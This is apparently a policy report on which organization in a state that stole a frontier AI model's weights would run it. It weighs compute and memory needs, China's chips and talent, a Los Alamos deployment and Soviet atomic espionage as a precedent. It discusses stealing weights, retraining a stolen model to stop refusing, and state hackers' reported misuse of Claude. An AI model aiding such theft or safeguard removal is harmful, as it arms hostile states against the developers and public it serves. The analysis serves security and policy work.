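# Which organization in a thieving state would run a stolen frontier AI model

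## What happens between stealing an AI model and using it?

A frontier AI model is one that is among the most capable at the time. The best known come from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run the models on machines they control or rent and sell access to customers. A foreign state that wanted more than a customer's access could try to steal one. If it succeeded, it would have a very large file and would have to decide which of its organizations should run it. The hackers who took the file might keep it or pass it to the army, a state-owned company, a private technology firm or a laboratory. Each of these would use the model for different purposes and guard it with different levels of care.

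The file holds the model's weights. A chatbot's underlying model is a mathematical function, f(x, W), where x is the input, such as a question, and W is the weights, a list of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions or more. The architecture, f, is the fixed formula for combining the two. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs enormous amounts of text through the function, and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the text. After training, the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer splits the input into tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words), uses the function to pick a likely next token, adds it to the input and repeats.

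A model's weights work the same for a thief as for their owner. RAND (2024), an American research organization that interviewed 32 experts on how developers could protect their weights, listed only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power for inference, which for a frontier model means a good number of expensive chips. The other is the architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from their structure anyway. RAND put the price of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The same money would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old now, but weights are worth stealing because the thief avoids paying for training, which costs far more than inference.

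Other thefts from an AI company yield less. Someone who steals the training code gets f and a method for finding W, but must still supply the data, chips and months of computing. A stolen chip design is even further from a working model, because it is useless without a factory that can make the chip. In distillation, the copier doesn't take the weights, but collects the model's outputs and trains a different model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that US agencies had accused China-based companies of doing this to American models.

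Stolen weights come without the know-how that produced them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Banerjee argues that weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer works. He makes an exception for a model trained on the developer's internal documents, because a thief could get trade secrets by asking it. He also thinks that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of those secrets already. A state with only the weights cannot readily build the model's successor, and its copy loses value whenever someone releases a better model.

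### The public record

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft of any kind as of December 2025.

A year later the broader finding needs a correction. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, acknowledged that a breach in early October had affected the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited set of customers, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the material more specifically as incomplete model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators blamed a well-known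 criminal group with financial motives. Criminals therefore appear to have accessed unfinished models belonging to a hosting firm's customers, which is quite different from a government stealing OpenAI's best system.

RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaked onto the open internet, where no single body decided who would run them, so the leaks are weak evidence of what a government would do with a secret copy.

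The lack of a known case may offer little comfort, because a state that stole a frontier model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* described security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that a company at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. However, Anthropic's own risk report in August had put state attackers with novel chains of software exploits "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

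People close to the problem expect states to try to steal AI models. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. But there is no such theft to study, so evidence about who would run a stolen model has to come from what states did with other stolen technology, who has the chips and engineers, and how secrecy and rivalry keep agencies from sharing.

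### Four roles and seven candidates

Stealing and using a model involves four jobs that are easy to confuse. The collector carries out the theft. The custodian holds the stolen copy and decides who may use it. The operator runs the model, on its own machines or on borrowed ones. The end user uses the output and may never handle the file.

One organization could do all four jobs. A signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications, might steal the weights with its own hackers, run them in its own data center and give the results to its own analysts. The jobs could also be split among four organizations that have little contact with one another. For example, a spy service might take the file, a committee under the head of government might hold it, a state telecommunications company might run it in a closed data center, and a missile design bureau might send in engineering problems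 and get back answers.

The custodian can share the model in two ways. It can hand over the file, which makes the recipient another custodian that can copy it again. Or it can run the model itself and let other agencies send in questions, much as OpenAI does with paying customers, so that the number of users can grow while there is still only one copy. A government that "shares" a stolen model could be doing either, and the two carry different risks.

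An intelligence service is an obvious candidate to run the stolen model because it may well be the organization that steals it, and so would have the file from the first day. In China, that would most likely be the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence and security service. The other probable thief is a military unit, which in China would belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Intelligence services and militaries employ many hackers, but building and serving large AI models is not their usual work. Some governments also use hacking contractors, private companies that break into networks for official customers. A contractor that stole the model could secretly keep a copy, regardless of its customer's orders.

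Other organizations might receive the model from someone else. A state-owned firm, such as a telecommunications operator or an arms maker, takes direction from the government and may have data centers. A private national champion, a company the government favors as its leader in an industry, is more likely to employ people who train and run such models every week, though it may also have foreign customers to lose. A research institute has scientists and, if it does defense work, some practice in keeping secrets. The government could also set up a new body for the purpose and staff it with people from all the other candidates.

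### What a state would want the model for

Which of these candidates would run the model depends heavily on why the state stole it. Banerjee lists motives for theft. He says he dictated the list in seven minutes and polished it for an hour, and it contains arguments but no data. It is still useful, partly because he doubts several of the motives.

There is more evidence about hacking than about any other use, because state-linked hackers have already tried it with American models they did not have to steal. Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese government was backing used its Claude coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into 30 targets, including technology firms and government agencies, according to The Information. A later Anthropic report, covering misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, described a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20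 organizations, according to the security news site CyberScoop. An agency that wanted a stolen model for hacking would want to keep it close to its hackers and hide the list of targets from everyone else. This suggests that the collector itself, or the contractor that already does its break-ins, would run the model.

Codebreaking is an even stronger reason to expect an intelligence service to run the model. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and it says adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, as Faisal reports. A signals intelligence agency that has stored years of traffic it can't read would value a model that could repeat those discoveries. The agency would also have strong reasons to tell no one, including other parts of its own government.

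Banerjee expects that a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests, then use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Surveillance at home is a job for a domestic security service, which has the files on citizens. Weapons work belongs to military institutes and state arms firms, because they employ the specialists who can judge an answer about a warhead or a guidance system. These institutes and firms also hold secret data, so they would probably want the model inside their own buildings, or at least on a closed network.

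The motive for theft that Banerjee takes most seriously is faster AI research, and for that purpose an intelligence service looks like the wrong operator. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI has an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole the model could use it for its own research and perhaps take the lead. An intelligence service with no serious AI research program would gain little from this, while a national champion that trains its own frontier models could gain a great deal. So could a new state laboratory, if the government first moved the right researchers and chips into it.

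The same argument makes unreleased models more attractive targets, because a state can often rent a public one through an intermediary. Restrictions can make a public model more attractive to steal too, because theft is the only way to get it while nobody can buy access. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company shut off access for everyone.

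Commercial use would also favor a national champion, though Banerjee doubts it would be profitable. He argues that Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI's prices, and that a developer whose unreleased model was stolen could release it and compete. Public use would also risk exposure. A developer can train its model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If it typed that phrase into a suspicious foreign service and got the reaction, it would know the service was running its model. Chinese companies, moreover, may not need the stolen product. Axios reported that one ranking put GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. A Chinese firm with a model like that would gain more from studying a stolen one in private than from selling it.

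Resale is the oddest case because the operator would be in another country. Banerjee imagines governments paying $100 million or more for a stolen model, but then largely doubts it, because the model would add little if free ones are only a couple of months behind the frontier. Bengio and colleagues put the gap at up to a year, which would make a stolen model more valuable. A market for illicit access does exist. 林 links the Fireworks breach to criminals who resell access to language models, and cites a finding by Google's security teams that such fraud can cost a victim as much as $100,000 in a single day. But these criminals sell access through hijacked accounts, so their prices are little guide to what a government would pay for weights.

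### What the operator decides

When Anthropic discovered the September 2025 campaign, it banned the accounts and alerted the targets. It could do this because it controlled access to the model the hackers were using. A developer can't ban accounts on a stolen copy. The organization that runs the copy decides who can log in, whether anyone reads the logs, and what happens when the model does something its users did not intend.

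Bengio and colleagues observe that thieves would not face the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that now push frontier companies to deploy their models safely. That seems right for a spy service, but less clearly so for a national champion with customers abroad, which would risk considerable harm to its reputation and business if the theft came out. Fear of exposure might still make such a company more secretive without making it more careful.

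The operator also affects whether the copy spreads. Bengio and colleagues point out that once weights can be publicly downloaded, nobody can recall all the copies. If a ministry passes the file to a company, the weights are still not public, but the company's employees now have them within reach, and a third country could steal them from the company's network.

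## How much computing power and expertise does running a stolen model take?

To run a stolen model, an organization needs enough AI chips to hold the weights, more chips as users are added, and people who can get the model running. The smallest useful setup would fit in a locked room, while the largest would need thousands of chips and a staff that few organizations have.

### Fitting the model into memory

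A model answers quickly only when all its weights sit in the fast memory on the AI chips. The memory needed is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bytes each one takes up, plus some working memory. American developers don't publish the size of their best models, so the nearest guide is the large Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. One of these, DeepSeek V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 1,600 gigabytes.

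Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model's 1,600 gigabytes of weights need at least twelve chips. Twelve would leave only 92 gigabytes for everything else. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the thief would use two servers, which have 2,256 gigabytes in total and 656 left over once the weights are loaded.

The spare memory holds intermediate results for every conversation, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer. If a hundred people used the two servers at once, each would have about 6.5 gigabytes of the spare memory.

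The calculation gives the right answer for DeepSeek R1, a smaller model that many people already run. It has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 671 gigabytes of memory, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes. vLLM's recipe *DeepSeek R1*, from the makers of that free inference program, uses one such server by default. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, it would need at least 20 H200s, which would take three servers. Three servers would also hold the stolen model in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario in which China steals about three terabytes of weights from an American company.

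None of this is expensive for a state. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. At that average price of about $30,000 a chip, 16 chips would cost just under $500,000. Even states with far fewer chips than China, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, could probably find that many.

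### From one copy to a research workforce

One copy of the model can serve many users. Reading the weights from memory takes much of the time needed to produce a token, so inference software uses each reading for many conversations at once. As more people join, the chips produce more text in total, but each person gets it more slowly.

A chip's text output is harder to determine than its memory capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* more cautiously assumes 0.8 million tokens an hour, or 222 a second, for each H100-equivalent. An H100-equivalent is the calculating power of one H100, Nvidia's older chip, and by that measure an H200 counts as roughly one.

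These two rates give a rough idea of what each use would take, assuming every user or agent gets 50 tokens a second. An agent is a model working through a task on its own, with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

| Use | Users or agents at once | Chips at 982 tokens a second | Chips at 222 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for analysts | about 70 to 310 | 16 | 16 |
| Hacking campaign | 1,000 | 51 | 225 |
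| AI research | 50,000 | about 2,500 | about 11,000 |
| AI research on the scale of *AI 2027* | 200,000 | about 10,000 | 45,000 |

The lower chip counts may be underestimates. In the SemiAnalysis test, the model read eight tokens for every one it wrote. If the 982 tokens include the ones it read, those counts must be multiplied by nine, and a thousand agents need about 460 chips. A stolen frontier model could also be larger and slower than R1. A few hundred chips for a thousand agents seems a reasonable planning estimate.

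A few dozen analysts asking questions about intercepted messages would hardly strain two servers. Even a few hundred would hardly strain them, because most wouldn't be using the model at any given moment.

Chips are not the obstacle to hacking with a stolen model. A thousand agents would make a large hacking operation. The Chinese-backed campaign of September 2025 went after about 30 targets, so a thousand agents would allow more than 30 for each. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in that campaign. They also report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested a public model on a simulated attack on a company, and each full attempt cost about £65. The attempts got only a little more than halfway through the attack, but at that price a government could make a thousand of them for £65,000.

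AI research is different because it needs so many chips. In *AI 2027*, the American company runs 200,000 copies of its model as programmers, which would take tens of thousands of chips, judging by the table. The experiments that the copies propose also need chips, and could easily double the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025.

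A good team can do much better than these averages. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's published figures for its whole public service over one day in February 2025. The company used an average of 226.75 servers, or 1,814 chips, to produce 168 billion tokens. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, even with the time spent reading prompts included. Since each user got only 20 to 22 tokens a second, some 90,000 answers were in progress at any time. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek put their rental value at $87,072 for the day. DeepSeek had the advantage, however, of having built both the model and the software that ran it.

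### The software and the people

The weights are useless without a program that carries out the model's calculations in the right order. A thief could download such a program for a public model, but not for an unreleased OpenAI or Anthropic model. Unless the hackers also took the developer's inference code, someone has to work out the architecture from the weights file and write the program from scratch.

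A good engineer might get a simple version running in days or weeks, but it would probably be painfully slow. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek V4 from its release and found that its performance improved a hundredfold within 26 days. The model was public, and engineers at many companies were competing to speed it up. A team working on secret weights would have no such help and couldn't even ask a question on a public forum.

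Much of the difficulty comes from splitting the model across machines. Large models today are mostly "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that serving such a model efficiently takes several linked servers, with different experts on different chips. At every layer, each token may have to travel to another chip and back, and connections between servers are much slower than those inside one. If the engineers arrange this badly, chips sit idle waiting for data.

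Published speeds for DeepSeek's models on H100 chips vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports only 74.2 tokens a second per chip, a thirteenth of the H200 figure at the same speed per user. Memory probably explains part of this, because R1 needs 671 gigabytes and eight H100s have only 640, so the model has to run across two servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an attempt by a team of open-source developers to match DeepSeek's own performance. Using 12 servers of H100s, they got 22,300 output tokens a second per server, or about 2,800 per chip. Their prompts were shorter, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a good deal of a difference that large comes from engineering.

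To move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, engineers have to rewrite and retest the low-level routines that make it fast, because those are specific to a chip. If the new chip can't calculate with the original one-byte numbers, they can store each number in two bytes, which doubles the memory to 3.2 terabytes, or convert the weights and check that the model still performs as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats the quality of Huawei's chips and software as an open question. DeepSeek seems satisfied with them. In September 2026, Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* described a reported plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference. The engineers who do that work will also know how to move a stolen model to Huawei's chips.

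Retraining is harder still. A state would have to retrain the model to stop it refusing requests or to teach it the contents of secret files. The usual method adjusts the model's weights and takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer must keep the weights, the corrections to them and a running record of past corrections. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 25.6 terabytes, which would take 182 H200 chips to hold, not counting working memory. Another method leaves the stolen weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. It needs little more hardware than inference does and would probably be enough to remove refusals. Someone still has to prepare the training examples and notice if the retraining has damaged the model's other abilities.

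AI could make up for some missing expertise. Once a slow first copy was running, its operators could use it to write the software for a faster one. This would most help an organization that already had a few competent engineers, because one with none would struggle to get the first copy running or to tell whether the new software was correct.

### How many chips China has, and who holds them

China is the state most likely to have the chips for every use in the table. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total consists of about 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and just over a million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

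A second ChinaTalk writer started from how much AI the country uses and also arrived at 2.8 million. This is weak support for the first estimate, because the second depends on an assumption that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would have given 1.9 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) roughly agrees with ChinaTalk once both count the same chips. It estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of an eighth, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips and the smaller Chinese brands. Without those, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.2 million, or 6 percent of the world total.

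The million rented chips are almost no use for running a stolen model. Many belong to foreign companies or sit in countries that cooperate with the United States, and nobody would want to load OpenAI's stolen weights onto them. That leaves about 1.8 million chips in the country. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.19 million.

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of the 1.8 million by owner. Epoch AI puts all Chinese buyers into one category, and the other evidence consists of purchases, plans and shipments that don't add up to a total. Still, that evidence suggests that the big technology companies have most of the chips.

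ByteDance, which owns TikTok, bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, according to Liu's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. Chinese regulators then stopped it from using them in new data centers, so some of them are idle. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, mostly in cloud computing and data centers. Alibaba also designs its own chips and shipped about 265,000 of them, according to industry data cited in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*.

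Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe the specialist AI labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as short of computing power, whereas Alibaba can draw on its own cloud. DeepSeek will have much more computing power if its data center in Inner Mongolia goes ahead.

State-owned telecom operators also run large clusters of Huawei chips, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). In *China's AI compute centers*, Tao (2025) counted more than 30 cities developing AI computing centers, led by technology companies and state-owned enterprises. A ministry that wanted a few hundred chips for a secret project could presumably borrow them from one of these operators or centers without much trouble.

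Universities and state institutes seem to have little computing power by comparison. The 56 chips that C4ADS found are not all in one place, and together they would make only seven servers. C4ADS also notes that buyers often hide restricted Nvidia chips inside large mixed orders, so the true number must be higher by an unknown amount.

More records are available on the military's computing power, but they don't give a total either. Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen, and found that the PLA was still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips years after the United States banned their sale. Its suppliers and buyers formed a network of 374 companies and institutions. About 500 of the records show military units trying to get such chips, according to Tom's Hardware, but a tender doesn't always show what the unit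 received. Costello concludes that the American controls caused friction and shortages without cutting off access. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, the Emerging Technology Observatory uses thousands of PLA documents to argue that better American chips would help the military develop and use AI. If so, the chips it has now are presumably not enough for everything it wants to do.

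The only estimate is ChinaTalk's guess that surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI together use about 45,000 H100-equivalents. The writer says he is least confident in this figure, and cameras may account for much of it. If the security services and the army control only a tenth of that, or about 4,500, they could still spare 225 chips for a hacking campaign but not 11,000 for AI research.

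Talent is more concentrated than chips. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organizations that build powerful open models. Nearly all the ones they name are companies, from Alibaba and Tencent to startups such as MiniMax. The main example of a nonprofit or university lab is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The list includes no spy agency or army unit, though these would probably keep such work secret. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor argues that a secret state AI project would be easy to hide but hard to staff. She says China has a limited number of star researchers, who form a tight circle, and many of them have lived abroad. The government would be wary of letting them in but would have no real alternative. She therefore imagines the state absorbing part of a company rather than building a secret laboratory.

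Star researchers matter less for running a model than for developing one. Engineers who can keep a large model running are far more common than researchers who can design the next one, and many organizations have had a chance to practice on free Chinese models.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in New Mexico that designs nuclear weapons, has already run the weights of an American frontier model on its own machine, with the developer's permission. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

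In May, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The article describes a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed in August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had been moved to a classified network, and that researchers there would use the model for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

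Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip from the same family as the H100. That puts it between the hacking campaign and the research workforce in the table. At ChinaTalk's rate, it could run about 11,000 agents if it did nothing else, but the laboratories also use it to simulate nuclear weapons.

The laboratory's head of high-performance computing told Vox that demand was "immediately overwhelming". Moving Venado to a classified network also cut off some unclassified research projects, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers. An agency with a stolen model should expect a similar shortage of computing power, because people with clearance would want to use the model and the chips on the secret network would be unavailable for other work.

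The case shows that a weapons laboratory can host a frontier model, and the weights were on site about four months after the announcement. It is weaker evidence that such a laboratory could do so without help, because OpenAI and Microsoft took part in the deployment. OpenAI also promised a careful review of uses and advice on safety from researchers with security clearances. A thief would have none of these people. Los Alamos has run some of the world's fastest computers since the 1940s, yet the leader of its computational sciences division said of AI that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here".

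### Is stolen technology hard to absorb?

There is a well-known argument that thieves get less from advanced technology than they hope. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Doing its own research makes a company better at understanding other people's, and a company that stops may fall so far behind that it can no longer tell what is worth copying.

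Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, applied this thinking to weapons. Before the First World War, Germany could quickly match Britain's new Dreadnought battleship because it had the shipyards, steelworks and engineers. China had much less success in trying to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. They argue that modern weapons are so complex that much of the knowledge behind them exists only in the experience of large teams. Espionage helped China, but it still couldn't build a good jet engine. They conclude that imitation has become harder, even though states can now steal secrets over the internet.

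The argument is much weaker when applied to AI weights. A thief who steals an aircraft's blueprint still has to build the aircraft, whereas stolen weights are already the finished product and can be copied perfectly for free. To run them, the thief needs only chips and inference software, both of which are easier to get than a jet engine industry.

A stolen model would also be valuable without improvement. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of browser software, the best closed models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which is roughly how a thief would run them. A Chinese hacking unit with an unmodified copy of one of those models would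 have had a much better tool than the best one it could download.

Gilli and Gilli's argument applies again when the thief wants to improve the model, because that takes the kind of know-how they had in mind, which the weights don't contain. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar distinction for countries that depend on foreign AI. They argue that most of these countries can hope to control inference but not to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, since the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

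In *AI 2027*, a plausible fictional scenario whose authors consulted many experts, how much a country gains from theft also depends largely on what it can already do. Chinese spies and hackers steal the model, and the country's leading AI lab then "scrambles" to run it efficiently. The lab is well placed to do this because it was already building models about six months behind the best American ones. Russia's spies also steal research secrets from American AI companies, but Russia gains little because it has no comparable project in which to use them.

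China as a whole probably has the capacity to absorb a stolen frontier model, since its companies build models that are not far behind. But Cohen and Levinthal's point about firms applies just as well to ministries. An intelligence officer can't draw on the expertise of DeepSeek's engineers if he isn't allowed to tell them that the stolen model exists.

### What each organization could manage alone

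A hacking contractor could probably afford two servers and run one copy for its own staff, especially if it had already practiced on free models. It would struggle to run a thousand agents. At the prices C4ADS found, 225 chips would cost nearly $7 million, and renting them would mean putting the stolen file on someone else's machines.

An intelligence service or a military cyber unit could run a stolen copy for its analysts, and very likely for a hacking campaign too. A large state could easily afford this, and a small team of engineers would be enough, though they might waste a lot of computing power at first. The service could also remove the model's refusals. Over the following months it would fall behind the frontier, and it could catch up only by stealing a newer model.

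A weapons institute with a comparable supercomputer could do what Los Alamos did, but it would need more time without OpenAI staff to answer questions. Its scientists could judge the model's answers in their own field better than anyone else. A state telecom operator has enough chips to serve whole ministries, but it is less clear that it has the people to move an unfamiliar model onto them or retrain it.

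Using the model to speed up AI research is beyond all of these. It takes thousands of chips to run the agents, more for their experiments, and researchers who can tell a promising result from a useless one. An AI startup has the researchers but might have to borrow the chips. Only a large technology company with its own cloud and frontier models already has both. A new state laboratory would start with neither and could get them only by taking researchers and chips from the companies.

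## Who received the atomic secrets stolen for the Soviet Union?

Stalin's government set up such a laboratory to use stolen technology, taking its scientists and some of its equipment from other institutes. From 1941, Soviet spies in Britain and the United States passed on thousands of pages about the Allied effort to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb in August 1949. Archives that opened after 1991 show how the stolen papers got from the spies to the laboratory and who could read them on the way.

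### A year without a scientific reader

Two Soviet services collected atomic secrets. The NKVD, Stalin's secret police, also spied abroad. The GRU, the military intelligence service, had some of the best sources. According to Physics Today, these included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the British bomb project and later at Los Alamos.

The first important report reached Moscow from London in September 1941. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a study for the US Air Force Academy, recounts that an NKVD agent described a meeting of the British uranium committee, which had concluded that Britain could develop a bomb in two years. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, thought the reports were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive scientific dead end (Cook, *Radioactive Leak*). Stalin had the same suspicion, and the German army was advancing on Moscow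 at the time.

It isn't clear how long Beria held the information back. Shamberg dates Beria's letter to Stalin to March 1942. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) describes a fact sheet that Beria prepared for Stalin that autumn. A review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* defends Beria, arguing that he directed the atomic espionage from the start and was the first to alert Stalin. Beria could have ordered more reports while still doubting the ones he had.

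In 1942, the government asked several scientists whether to restart nuclear research but didn't tell them about the intelligence, according to another review of Holloway's book, in The New York Review of Books. The physicist Igor Kurchatov is the first scientist known to have read the stolen papers. He began in the autumn of 1942, about a year after the London report. On November 27, he sent an analysis to Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, who was overseeing nuclear research for the government. Kovalchuk and colleagues note that Kurchatov also proposed a special committee under Molotov, which would include scientists, to run the effort. Stalin created such a committee almost three years later and put Beria in charge.

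### Kurchatov and the stolen papers

In February 1943, the State Defense Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, made Kurchatov the scientific leader of a small atomic project. Molotov supervised it, and his deputy, Beria, was responsible for supplying the intelligence. Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy head of government, helped oversee it day to day. Kurchatov got his own institute in Moscow, Laboratory No. 2. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, he started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and 500 square meters of space.

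He read the stolen documents and wrote evaluations of them for Pervukhin. By mid-1943, he had told Pervukhin that 237 documents were of great value, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Corporation article about Holloway's book, quotes a passage in which he told Pervukhin that espionage had let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) describes a 14-page memorandum in which he reported that the Allies had settled a major technical question the opposite way from what Soviet physicists and chemists expected. An intelligence officer could have translated the stolen document but probably wouldn't have noticed that it should change the research program.

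Kurchatov needed permission to show the papers to anyone else. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* describes a rule that let him share them with his deputies for particular areas of the project if Pervukhin authorized it. According to The New York Review of Books, he couldn't share the British reports with other scientists at all. That account concerns the beginning of the project, and the rule may have loosened as the papers came to cover metallurgy, chemistry and engineering, which no single physicist could judge. Several leading scientists eventually saw some of the material, including Yuli Khariton, who later led the design of the bomb.

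Even Kurchatov didn't know everything Soviet intelligence later claimed to have known. In July 1943, he wrote in a memo that the Americans might achieve a nuclear chain reaction "in the near future", although they had done so in December 1942. Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow* uses the memo to challenge the memoirs of Pavel Sudoplatov, a former NKVD general, who wrote that Moscow had a full report of the experiment by January 1943. The NKVD could have had the report and kept it from Kurchatov, but it had no obvious reason to, since he was the person who most needed it.

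The laboratory grew slowly. On April 1, 1943, Kurchatov wrote to Pervukhin for help in getting a single physicist out of the army. A year later, Laboratory No. 2 had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists, according to Shamberg. Meanwhile, the spies kept delivering material. In September 1944, Kurchatov spent a month on a preliminary study of 3,000 new pages and then appealed to Beria. In his letter of September 29, he contrasted the enormous effort abroad with the "completely unsatisfactory" situation at home. In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and colleagues reproduce, he also blames shortages of raw materials and the lack of unified leadership.

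That December, the State Defense Committee put Beria in charge of the uranium work, but he still did not treat it as urgent. The Carnegie Corporation quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria had "suspected disinformation" from the beginning. Neither he nor Stalin gave the project everything it needed until August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By then, Soviet intelligence had been reporting on the bomb for almost four years.

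### The edict of August 20, 1945

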